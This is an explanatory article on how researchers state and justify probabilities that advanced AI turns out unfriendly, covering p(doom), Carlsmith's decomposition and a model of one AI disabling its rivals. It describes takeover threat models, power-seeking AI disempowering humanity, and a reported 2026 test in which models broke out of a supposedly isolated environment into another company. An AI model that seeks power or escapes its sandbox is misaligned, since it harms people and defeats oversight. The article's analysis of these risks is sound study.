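# Subjective probabilities that an AI project builds unfriendly AI first, and how they are justified

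## The question, its origin and the basic terms

Some researchers expect people to one day build an artificial intelligence powerful enough to shape the future according to its own goals. Some of them state a personal probability that the first such system will have goals that conflict with human interests. This is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes a claim, given what that person knows. Two well-informed people can assign very different probabilities to the same claim, and so far no experiment can show which of them is nearer the truth. Stating such probabilities about AI became common in the 2000s in a small circle around one American institute, and people in that circle also began the argument over whether the numbers mean anything.

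### Friendly and unfriendly AI

The institute was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the terms. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) called a benevolent AI "Friendly" and described the design features that he thought would produce one. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a shorter introduction from the institute, uses the word for an AI whose actions benefit humanity on the whole, and calls the opposite kind hostile or "unFriendly". Writers have since mostly dropped the capital letters, and "misaligned AI" is now the more common name for an unfriendly one.

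Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that an unfriendly AI could endanger people through indifference, without hating them. People need energy and materials to survive, and a very capable system might use those resources for something else. They also redefined "Friendly" in terms of a system's motivations instead of its behavior. In their account, a Friendly AI has benevolent motivations that stay in place while it rewrites itself.

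That shift matters when assigning a probability to unfriendly AI. If "unfriendly" means "destroys humanity", then it is true by definition that an unfriendly AI would destroy humanity, which gives no information about the chances. Defining the word by the AI's goals leaves open how often a system with bad goals would also have the power and opportunity to do great harm.

The institute thought it mattered whether friendly or unfriendly AI came first because an AI that is good at AI research could design a better version of itself, which could do the same. Repeated improvement might end in superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Yudkowsky described a "first-mover effect" that rests on two assumptions about the first AI to pass some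 threshold of intelligence: an unfriendly one could wipe out the human species, and a friendly one could stop a hostile AI from ever arising or from doing harm. Under those assumptions, someone has to get friendliness right only once, but must do so on the first attempt and before anyone less careful finishes.

If no single AI can overpower all the others, the order in which AIs arrive matters much less. Yudkowsky allowed that it may then be enough for most AIs to be friendly, much as a society survives a minority of criminals. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could pull so far ahead. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, he imagined a company whose tools improve its own tools until it can enter and dominate most industries, and he asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky wrote that he could not calculate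 the matter precisely from any confirmed theory, but he thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely and called them "the dominant probability", without giving a figure.

### The dispute of 2010

The question became pressing because of AI researcher Ben Goertzel's work on OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with something like the breadth of human thought. Goertzel had held the title of director of research at the institute and still advised it, and the institute had helped to fund OpenCog in 2008. When he wrote about the project on his blog in 2010, people influenced by the institute's views filled the comments. Several told him they hoped he would fail, saying that an AGI without a proof of friendliness would kill everyone.

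Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, replied on 29 October. The "Scary Idea" was his name for the claim that progress towards advanced AGI, without a design that is provably not dangerous, is highly likely to bring an involuntary end to the human race. He had looked for a clear argument for this claim and found none, so he put one together from what he had heard and read:

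1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a system that has them only roughly right may quickly drift into something with no respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely: the system improves itself over and over, its intelligence rises enormously, and humans have little hope of stopping it.
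4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably friendly design will very probably produce a system that does not respect the right of humans to exist.

Goertzel accepted that the conclusion followed from the premises. He found the first premise reasonably plausible but disagreed with the second, since human values have changed a great deal over time and seemed to him fairly robust. He considered the third, a hard takeoff, possible, but he expected a gradual approach to it and did not know how to estimate the odds. He had no strong sense of the probability of the fourth, at least for an AGI that seemed friendly without being provably so. His uncertainty about the last two premises does not imply that the danger is small. He objected mainly to the word "likely", because he thought the institute's supporters had shown that something frightening could happen and then talked as though they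 had shown that it probably would.

Other critics disputed the first premise, on which Goertzel had been lenient. One of them pointed out on LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky had founded, that programmers do not choose minds at random. The relevant share of unfriendly systems is the share among those that people might actually build, which could be high or low however vast the space of possible minds is.

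On 1 November, three days after Goertzel's essay, a LessWrong member posted a request to the institute. The member wanted someone convinced of the Scary Idea to state, "concisely and mathematically", the decision procedure that had made friendly AI their top priority. That person should also give their subjective probability distributions and explain how they had arrived at those numbers rather than others. The member wanted the paper to cover the likelihood of gradual versus explosive development, the feasibility of provably safe AGI, the possible harm from slowing research down, and the fact that most AI scientists disagreed. The member complained that an outsider who has only the final estimate cannot reassess it without the variables and the formula.

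One commenter replied that the probabilities had no mathematics behind them and could come only from human intuition. Even if you broke the question into small pieces and multiplied their probabilities, the commenter wrote, you would still be relying on guesses accurate only to within an order of magnitude. The member who had made the request answered that such guesses would do, because the post had asked only for a formula into which readers could put their own values, not for figures fit for academic peer review. Someone else said that putting made-up numbers through a formula would still produce a made-up number. Another reader doubted on professional grounds that such a paper would be useful, while a group of forum members in Southern California announced that they had already begun their own detailed risk analysis.

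Goertzel predicted in the thread that if anyone did lay out the argument formally, the uncertainty in the premises would leave a very wide probability distribution on the conclusion. He expected the result to support neither the Scary Idea, that building AGI without a provably friendly design will almost certainly turn out badly, nor the claim that it almost certainly will not.

The best-known defence of the numbers predates the quarrel by a few months. In July 2010 Michael Anissimov, who had co-written a 2009 paper on probabilistic forecasting of AI with people from the institute, told a mailing list to "stop taking the numbers so damn seriously". The post of 1 November quoted that line, and a reader then supplied the rest of the passage. Anissimov argued that anyone who reasons with a phrase such as "pretty likely" has to turn it into a number anyway, and has to guess which number the speaker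 meant. A speaker who states a number can put it on record, where others can check it and the speaker can revise it. This is a good reason to say "70 per cent" instead of "pretty likely", but it doesn't justify choosing 70 over 20, which is what the LessWrong member had asked about.

The size of the estimate also matters. When the possible loss is far larger than the possible gain, people who agree that disaster is "very unlikely" can reach opposite decisions, depending on how unlikely they mean. In another discussion of Goertzel's essay, a commenter gave successful AI development a value of plus 1, human extinction a value of minus 1,000,000, and stopping to work on friendliness first a value of 0. With a 1 per cent chance of extinction, going ahead has an expected value of about minus 9,999. If the whole argument for danger has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, the expected value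 is still about minus 99, so stopping is better. Another participant thought the 1 per cent was two to three orders of magnitude too high. A cut of two orders brings the expected value to roughly zero, and a cut of three makes it positive.

### What a subjective probability is

When such a number doesn't come from a calculation, it is usually defined through betting. The bet can be a ticket that pays $100 if a claim turns out true and nothing otherwise. A person's probability for the claim is the price, as a share of the $100, at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. Someone who considers $30 the fair price has a probability of 0.3, or odds of 7 to 3 against.

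A bet is awkward to use for the end of the world, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings. A comparison can measure the same probability without any payment. The person imagines an urn with 100 balls, 30 of them red, and considers whether the claim seems more or less likely than drawing a red ball. They then change the number of red balls until the two seem equally likely. The proportion of red balls at that point is their probability for the claim.

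Prices of this kind must be consistent with each other. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey noted this in a 1926 essay, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked it out independently in the following decade. Their result is called the Dutch book argument, a "book" being a bookmaker's set of bets. Suppose a person prices a ticket on "the first such system will be unfriendly" at $60 and a ticket on the opposite, which covers both a friendly system and no system at all, at $55. A bookmaker sells the person both tickets for $115.

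| What happens | First ticket pays | Second ticket pays | Paid for both | Result for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first such system is unfriendly | $100 | $0 | $115 | −$15 |
| Anything else | $0 | $100 | $115 | −$15 |

The buyer loses $15 whatever happens, and the bookmaker can arrange this without knowing anything about AI. If the prices add up to less than $100, say $60 and $30, the bookmaker buys both tickets from the person for $90 and collects $100, so the person loses $10. Only prices that add up to exactly $100 avoid a certain loss. De Finetti showed that the other basic rules of probability follow in the same way. A set of probabilities that obeys these rules is called coherent.

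A person with those two prices has valued the same thing in two incompatible ways, and the sure loss to a bookmaker makes the contradiction visible. The contradiction exists even if the person refuses to bet, as sensible people do when strangers offer them clever combinations of tickets.

Coherence is a surprisingly weak requirement. Someone who gives the unfriendly outcome a probability of 0.99 and its opposite 0.01 is coherent, and so is someone who reverses the figures. The Dutch book argument shows how each person's probabilities must fit together, but not that either person's number is wrong. So Anissimov could be right that the numbers have a clear meaning, while the people who complained that they were pulled out of thin air were also right that a clear meaning doesn't justify them.

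The betting definition also helps interpret Goertzel's wide distribution. Suppose someone works through the premises and concludes that the chance of disaster could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, with every value equally plausible. Their fair price for the ticket is still the average, $50, so being very unsure about a probability does not make it small. The width of the distribution indicates how much the price might change with better information.

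### Conditional probability

Much confusion about AI risk comes from leaving out an "if". A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. In symbols, where the upright bar stands for "given",

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

The probability of A given B is the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if A happens and is refunded if B does not. Suppose a person gives a 50 per cent chance that somebody builds a powerful AI this century, and a 40 per cent chance that the first one is unfriendly if somebody does. The chance that both happen is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. The person could honestly give either 40 or 20 per cent as the chance of unfriendly AI, depending on whether they assume that somebody builds a powerful AI, and in a conversation the two figures will look like a disagreement.

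In a LessWrong exchange, one commenter put the risk that an unfriendly AI kills everyone at "well over 50%", assuming that strong AI and a hard takeoff are possible. Asked where this estimate came from, a defender replied that things go well only if a researcher who cares about friendliness finishes first and succeeds in making the system friendly. The defender thought both were unlikely and put the chance of the two together at less than half. The structure of this argument is sound, provided the second probability is conditional on such a researcher finishing first. But two probabilities below a half multiply to less than a quarter, so the premises support a higher risk than the one given. They also leave out the possibility that a project with no interest in friendliness produces a harmless system anyway.

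Which project finishes first matters if the conditional probability of an unfriendly system, given that a project wins, differs between projects. In 2001 one could easily believe in a large difference, since according to *What is Friendly AI?* making an AI friendly would take little extra work compared with building AI at all. Yudkowsky later became much more pessimistic. *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, from the online material to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, gives AI researchers almost no chance of success and concludes that it does not matter whether good or bad people build superintelligence. On this view, the probability of an unfriendly system is close to 1 whichever project finishes first.

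### Frequencies and the output of models

Two other kinds of number are written the same way as a personal probability. One is a frequency, the share of cases in which something happened. An insurer who charges for a 1 per cent risk of fire has records of many houses. Yudkowsky remarked that such statistics exist for asteroid strikes but not for AI. There has been no first superintelligence yet and there can be only one, and strict frequentists deny that such a one-off event has a probability. A person who says "10 per cent" about it is not reporting that one in ten civilisations met with disaster.

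The other kind of probability is the output of a model. The group in Southern California planned a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back through the failures that could combine to cause it. Users would enter a probability for each failure, and the tree would return a total. That total is reliable only if the tree has the right branches and the entries are sound. A person can therefore accept the arithmetic and still hold a different probability. For example, the tree might return 10 per cent. If the person thinks there is an even chance that the tree's structure is right, and would say 40 per cent if it were wrong, their own probability is 25 per cent, the average of the two.

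Anyone who states such a probability has to specify the event it refers to, and in 2010 people often did not. A LessWrong commenter had to remind others that the worry was about the first AGI to improve itself at high speed, which need not be the first AGI. The probability also needs a justification, because coherence alone permits almost any value, and the request of 1 November was essentially a request for one. It must also be revised when new evidence arrives. Goertzel wanted to learn about the risk by building early systems, such as "artificial toddlers" and robot butlers, and studying their ethics along with their intelligence. That programme is useful to someone who holds a probability only if some possible results would raise it and others would lower it.

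## What event the probability is about

People often use one percentage for several different claims about unfriendly AI. Take a company called Alpha that is trying to build an AI powerful enough to shape the future. Someone who worries about Alpha might have any of these in mind:

1. Alpha finishes first.
2. Alpha's AI would be unfriendly if Alpha finished first.
3. The first such AI is unfriendly, whoever builds it.
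4. AI causes human extinction by the end of 2036.

A person can give these four claims very different probabilities without contradiction. Suppose she is sure that somebody will eventually build such an AI. She gives Alpha a 10 per cent chance of finishing first because it has many rivals. She thinks well of its safety work, so she puts the chance of an unfriendly result at 20 per cent if Alpha wins and 60 per cent if any rival does. Weighted by each project's chance of winning, these figures give 56 per cent for the third claim. She also thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the first such AI exists by 2036, and a 30 per cent chance that an unfriendly one would have killed everyone by the deadline. If she ignores every other route to extinction, her probability for the fourth claim is 0.5 × 0.56 × 0.3, or about 8 per cent.

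So she can truthfully answer 10, 20, 56 or 8 per cent. She can also say 2 per cent, her chance that Alpha wins and its AI is unfriendly.

The rules of probability constrain these numbers only loosely. Her third figure cannot be lower than that 2 per cent, because the third claim is true if Alpha wins with an unfriendly AI. Her fourth figure could in principle be higher than her third, since a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen might kill everyone even if the first powerful AI were friendly. Alpha's engineers would mainly want to compare the second figure with the same figure for their rivals when deciding whether to carry on. A diplomat negotiating a ban would care more about the third and fourth.

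### Whether it matters who is first

The third claim matters most if the first system has a lasting advantage over the second. Yudkowsky thought this was possible, and Hanson doubted it. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein later built a simple model of the question, which covers only AIs that plan strategically and seek power. They call an outcome unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if several do.

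In the model, the first AI has a reason to disable its rivals before they can interfere, and the second has a reason to protect itself. The result depends on how long the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack, how long the follower needs to set up a defence, and how far the follower lags behind. A single AI comes to dominate if

attack time < lag + defence time.

Takeoff speed cancels out of this formula because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that takeoff lasts equally long for both systems. They define takeoff as the period in which a new system becomes free to act and able to attack or defend. Takeoff can still matter indirectly, because a system that comes out of it far more capable would need less time to attack.

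Suppose the second system arrives three weeks after the first. If an attack takes five days, the first system wins before the second exists. If an attack takes 60 days and a defence takes ten, the second system is safe 31 days after the first arrives, and arriving first gives no decisive advantage. Whether a gap of a few weeks is decisive therefore depends on how long an attack and a defence take.

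Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to derive a probability from this when nobody knows the times. In one example, a person expects a lag of months, an attack time of days and a defence time about half as long as the attack time. By assigning a probability to each possible ordering of the three, this person finds a chance of at least 92 per cent that one AI dominates. This is a lower bound because the lag and the defence time can add up to more than the attack time even when each is shorter than it. In another example, the lag averages 15, the attack time 30 and the defence time 3, in the same units and with little spread, and the chance of a single dominant AI is about 0.3 per cent.

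They chose these inputs to demonstrate the method. They tentatively think dominance by one AI is fairly likely, partly because research on cybersecurity suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. But heavy investment may shift the advantage to the defender, and more projects in the race would shorten the lag.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also argue that several AIs would probably be safer for people than one, though they concede that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs. If each new system has a 10 per cent chance of having goals compatible with human interests, a single dominant AI gives humanity a 10 per cent chance of a good result. In a large population of AIs, about a tenth would be on humanity's side, and people might survive as members of a coalition.

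Another problem with the comparison is that you can expect a tenth of the systems to be friendly only if each one's goals are determined independently. Companies that use similar training methods might all succeed or all fail, in which case having many AIs would add little safety.

A forecaster who cares about dominance should therefore define "first" as the first AI able to disable its rivals, and allow that there may never be one.

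### What counts as unfriendly

An AI might faithfully serve an owner who wants to rule the world. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, classify this as misuse, because the system may work as designed and the harm comes from a human's intentions. They reserve "misalignment" for systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. They also describe systemic risks, such as a gradual loss of human control as institutions come to depend on AI, which can arise even if no system behaves badly.

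The obedient AI does not fit the older vocabulary either. It is not Friendly in the sense that Yudkowsky and his colleagues used in 2010, because it has no benevolent motivations of its own. But calling it unfriendly would combine misalignment and misuse in one probability, although they have different remedies. Research that makes AI reliably obey its owner lowers the risk of misalignment but does nothing to stop a malicious owner, and might even help one. Counting misuse separately is clearer, and a forecaster who includes it should say so.

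An AI can also be unfriendly without killing anyone. Grey and Segerie count three outcomes as existential: extinction, permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. The third claim on the list would be true and the fourth false if an AI kept people comfortable but permanently took every important decision away from them, or if engineers noticed an unfriendly AI and switched it off in time.

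Even whether an outcome is permanent can be hard to judge. A commenter on *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* imagined a dictatorship in which AI keeps a single immortal person in power. Whether that future is beyond repair depends on the dictator's psychology, and the commenter objected to classifying every future as either good or irreversibly ruined.

### What counts as building

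Companies run their most advanced models internally before they sell them, and those models can harm outsiders before launch, so the launch date is a poor test of when someone has "built" a dangerous AI. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, one of them not yet released to the public, in a supposedly isolated environment. CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* that the tests led to a break-in at another AI company, Hugging Face.

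Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's definition handles this case better. They count an AI as "released" when it is autonomously pursuing its goals, whether its designers intended that, let it happen by accident or failed to stop the AI from bringing it about. A model running on a company's own servers could meet this test, but one that exists only as a stored file could not.

The probability also depends on whether the event includes takeovers by AI systems that other AI systems build. In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, published an estimate of a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover. He attributed 15 points to systems that people build, and 7 to a case in which the AI that people build does not take over but builds a smarter AI, and a takeover happens some day. An estimate that covers only the first powerful AI from a human project would leave out almost a third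 of the risk that Christiano saw.

### The term p(doom)

The usual shorthand for these probabilities is p(doom). The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used it first, in a LessWrong comment of 25 May 2009. It remained insider slang for years, then spread to newspapers and podcasts in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4.

The vagueness of the word "doom" probably mattered less in 2009, when many people on LessWrong expected a hard takeoff by a single AI. In that scenario, the chance of doom within a few years of the first such AI is close to the chance of doom at any time, and losing control is nearly the same event as dying. If progress is slower or several AIs share power, doom could come later, and people could lose control without dying.

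King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, complained that people were using "p(doom)" for the probability that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it kills us within 80 to 200 years, or that we die soon after somebody builds AGI or superintelligence. King added that some use it for extinction through AI at any time in the future, and that others include nuclear war and climate change. One reader pointed out that a person who thinks current language models will never become AGI, but that real AGI would be hard to control, could have a low p(doom) for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

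*Taboo P(doom)*, a LessWrong post, objects to lumping extinction together with disempowerment, because preventing them may require different measures and their starting estimates should probably differ. A commenter there noticed that "the probability that we're doomed" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the chance that something terrible will happen or the chance that it is already too late to prevent it. A person may put the first at 50 per cent and the second at zero.

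Christiano avoided much of this by giving a separate figure for each event, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* lists with his wording:

| Event | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| – because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| – for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

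He used "powerful" to mean capable of making human labour obsolete. Only half of his takeover risk involves the death of most people. His largest figure includes outcomes in which AI neither takes over nor kills most people, such as a permanent dystopia.

Reporters still wanted a single number. On a podcast, Christiano gave a "10-20 percent chance of AI takeover" with many or most humans dead, and Al-Sibai put the top of that range in the headline *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*. Lists of p(doom) figures usually give Christiano's as 50 per cent, which is close to his figure for an irreversibly damaged future.

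### Five warnings from autumn 2026

The figures became front-page news in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and explained why on X. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as quoted in RadarOnline's *AI Could 'Kill Us All' by 2030, Whistleblower Warns in Chilling Message* (2026). He was reporting other people's beliefs, and he gave no number. The word "could" also makes the claim weak enough that a colleague who puts the chance at 1 per cent could accept it.

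Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours. In the fuller text in Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*, he first agreed with Coxon, then wrote that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". That puts his deadline at September 2036, several years later than Coxon's. He attached no condition to the estimate, though his next sentence, that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, helps explain it. Financial Express, in *‘AI could kill all humans’*, noted that this was his personal view, not an official Anthropic estimate, and that he later called the risk from present models low.

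Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, soon changed "more than 10%" to "10%" and added the condition "without proper safeguards". The added condition is the more serious change, because a person can give a 10 per cent chance of extinction without safeguards, expect the safeguards to arrive, and think the actual risk is 1 per cent.

On 23 October Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, spoke at the NDTV World Summit. According to RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that AI will kill humanity within ten years. RadarOnline paraphrases this estimate instead of quoting it, so he may have attached a condition that the article leaves out.

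When asked whether humans might not be around in ten years, Nate Soares of MIRI said it looked to him like "more than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point," according to Business Today. The question indicates that he meant people dying, since "we don't have a decade" could otherwise mean losing control. Soares added that he does not save for retirement, which is one of the few ways a person can bet on the world ending. But he stopped contributing about a decade ago, so this is weak evidence for his present figure.

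The most carefully worded of the five statements is in an open letter that Nikola Jurkovic published to his family on Thanksgiving, 26 November. Jurkovic works at METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks. He compared the probability that humanity is "destroyed or disempowered before the end of 2030" to a coin toss, "absent a substantial deliberate slowdown of frontier AI development" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*). The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) includes the number and the year but omits the condition about a slowdown and doesn't specify that the risk is of destruction or disempowerment.

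| Speaker | Probability | Outcome | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | None given ("could") | Everyone dies | End of the decade | None stated |
| Hubinger | More than 10% | All humans die | September 2036 | None stated |
| Turner (paraphrased) | One in three | Humanity dies | October 2036 | None reported |
| Soares | More than 50% | Humans are no longer around | Ten years | None stated |
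| Jurkovic | About 50% | Humanity is destroyed or disempowered | End of 2030 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

One person could accept both Hubinger's and Jurkovic's figures, although they look far apart. Suppose she agrees with Jurkovic, thinks a slowdown has a 40 per cent chance of happening, and puts the risk by 2030 at 10 per cent if it does. Her overall risk estimate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 34 per cent. If half of the bad outcomes leave people alive but powerless, her probability that AI kills everyone by the end of 2030 is 17 per cent, which fits Hubinger's "more than 10%". Hubinger's statement is also compatible with Turner's and Soares's, because it only sets a minimum. Turner and Soares seem to disagree with each other, however, since they describe nearly the same outcome over nearly the same period.

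None of the five gave a probability that a particular company's AI would be unfriendly, though Coxon's criticism of Anthropic is about how that probability differs between companies. He said that Anthropic's staff are racing because they think nobody else will act responsibly. That is a reason to race only if Anthropic's system would be safer than a rival's by enough to outweigh the danger the race adds.

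### Forecasts that include a human response

Suppose astronomers find an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2040, and everyone expects space agencies to deflect it. The chance of an impact is low only because of the expected mission, so the low chance is not a reason to cancel it. To decide whether to launch, you need to know how likely an impact is both with and without the mission.

The same distinction applies to AI. The founder of 15.ai, a speech-synthesis website, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 was below 1 per cent, because humanity would always find ways to intervene. Jurkovic's figure of about 50 per cent assumes that one important kind of intervention does not happen. The two may still disagree about the danger, but the gap between their figures greatly exaggerates how much.

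"No response" is easy to define for the asteroid but much harder to define for AI, because people create the danger as well as the defences. If nobody did anything, there would be no AI. Companies also try to make their products controllable for commercial reasons, so some safety work would happen even if nobody feared extinction. Critics can fairly object that a forecast "assuming no safety effort" describes a world that will never exist. But the question is still worth asking, because companies acting on commercial incentives may fix only the faults that customers notice. A forecast is clearer if it names the particular measure that is missing, as Jurkovic did, although people could still argue over how large a "substantial" slowdown has to be.

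Because his 50 per cent forecast assumes no such slowdown, it no longer applies if governments impose one. Hubinger's unconditional figure would still apply, and if everyone is alive in 2036, that might be because warnings like his worked.

One of King's readers worried that people treat p(doom) like a constant of physics, when it depends on what they do about it. The forecast itself can change what they do. Suppose the true risk is 60 per cent when nobody is worried, and falls by one percentage point for every point of risk the public believes in. If everyone believes a forecast of 50 per cent, their precautions reduce the risk to 10 per cent, whereas if they believe a forecast of 10 per cent, the risk is 50 per cent. Only a forecast of 30 per cent remains correct once everyone believes it.

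A forecast can also make itself come true. If every company thinks its rivals would build an unfriendly AI, each has a reason to hurry and cut its own safety work, which makes an unfriendly AI more likely whoever wins. If they all expect their rivals to be careful, they can take more time, and that expectation could also prove accurate if enough of them do.

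## Building an estimate from its parts

Once a forecaster has decided which event a probability describes, they still need a number. Most people who show their working use decomposition: they split the event into stages, give each stage a probability and multiply. For three stages the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

Every probability after the first is conditional on the earlier stages having happened. Leaving out that condition can make the result badly wrong. Suppose it snows on 10 per cent of winter days, and a school closes on 80 per cent of snowy days but only 9 per cent of winter days overall. The chance of snow and a closure on the same day is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 per cent. Multiplying by the overall closure rate instead gives 0.9 per cent.

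### One in a billion

In August 2010, two months before Goertzel's essay, a LessWrong member accused Yudkowsky of overrating his own importance. The critic put the probability that Yudkowsky would play a critical role in a successful friendly AI project at less than one in a billion. Yudkowsky asked what the critic thought they knew about friendly AI that he didn't.

Another commenter checked the figure by splitting the event into parts:

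- a 10 per cent chance that AGI is easy enough for the world to build in the next few decades;
- a 1 per cent chance that, if so, a team of supergeniuses can build the friendly kind first;
- an independent 10 per cent chance that Yudkowsky manages to put such a team together.

The product is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the critic's figure. The commenter thought these inputs were conservative and couldn't see how quibbling over them would close such a large gap.

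The commenter then showed that even a reader who mostly sides with the critic ends up far above one in a billion. Suppose the reader gives a 90 per cent chance that the critic's model is right and a 10 per cent chance that the commenter's is. The reader's own probability is the weighted average:

0.9 × 0.000000001 + 0.1 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.00001.

That is one in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the model the reader considers unlikely. Replacing one in a billion with one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

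The critic found this unconvincing, said similar remarks "could be used to justify nearly anything", and promised to explain later. The worry is reasonable, because anyone can support a ridiculous claim with three modest-looking percentages, and a reader who gives every such model a weight of 10 per cent can never dismiss anything.

But the weights are probabilities too, so a reader can't give 10 per cent each to eleven models that contradict one another. A model with a weight of 10 per cent also can't add more than ten percentage points to the total. The method can therefore show that someone is too sure of a claim, but it can't make an unlikely claim probable. To stay below one in a billion, the critic would have to give the commenter's model a weight of less than one in 100,000. Three guesses in a forum comment may deserve little trust, but it is hard to justify trusting them that little.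 The critic has a stronger case against what people might conclude from the result. If someone multiplies one in 100,000 by the value of humanity's whole future, the product can outweigh almost any other cause, and a weight of 10 per cent chosen for illustration is a poor basis for that conclusion.

A different commenter disputed the one-in-a-billion figure by counting people. If AGI had only a 1 per cent chance of arriving soon, and ten critical roles in a friendly AI project went at random to qualified people, a probability of one in a billion would require 100 million candidates as well qualified as Yudkowsky. But about 3.3 million people worked in all computing and mathematical occupations combined. The critic replied that researchers differ in productivity by many orders of magnitude, and that the calculation assumed friendly AI would arrive before unfriendly AI.

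The second reply is that the commenter's method leaves out a stage. With 3.3 million equal candidates, the method gives about three in 100 million, so adding the missing stage would bring the total below one in a billion if that stage's probability were under about one in 30. Someone very pessimistic about friendly AI could accept a probability that low, but the tiny total would then mostly reflect the difficulty of the problem and would not be a criticism of Yudkowsky's opinion of himself.

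### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known decomposition of the danger itself is by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He worried that they would seek power because it is useful for almost any goal, and estimated the chance that this leads to an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe, in his sense, is roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

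| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above it | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
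| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith expected fully safe systems to be hard to build with present methods, because engineers select for good behaviour without directly controlling or understanding a system's goals. He stopped at 40 per cent for the third premise because a dangerous system also has to look attractive to deploy, and testing might expose many of the faults. He gave serious damage 65 per cent because smaller accidents might frighten people into acting first. He gave a 40 per cent chance that a trillion dollars of damage would lead to the loss of human control, because people might still contain the systems at that point.

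In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10 per cent, without revising the six figures in the report. He had already been very unsure of the original total. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and he said his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. He also suspected that such specific visions of the future are usually wrong, and noted that most people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

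The total also depends on the deadline. If a reader is certain that somebody will build such systems by 2070, the first 65 per cent becomes 100 and the total rises from about 5 to 8 per cent. Carlsmith's figures cover everyone who might build such systems, so a reader who wants to know about one company's AI would need to ask the middle questions separately for each project.

Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, assigned his own probabilities to the premises of Carlsmith's argument before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He got 3 per cent, then decided he had been too optimistic about the fourth premise and moved to about 4 per cent. He called the difference between their totals tiny compared with the overall uncertainty. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Shah used Carlsmith's premises and chose only the probabilities himself.

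### The multiple-stage fallacy

Five stages at 60 per cent each multiply to 8 per cent. At 80 per cent each the result is 33 per cent, and at 90 per cent it is 59 per cent. Few people can tell whether a vague judgement about the future deserves 60 or 80 per cent, yet over five stages that choice changes the result by a factor of about four.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argued that people who use the method tend to get totals that are too low. His main example was an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50 per cent chance, for a total of about 2 per cent. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had got through four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave 74 per cent.

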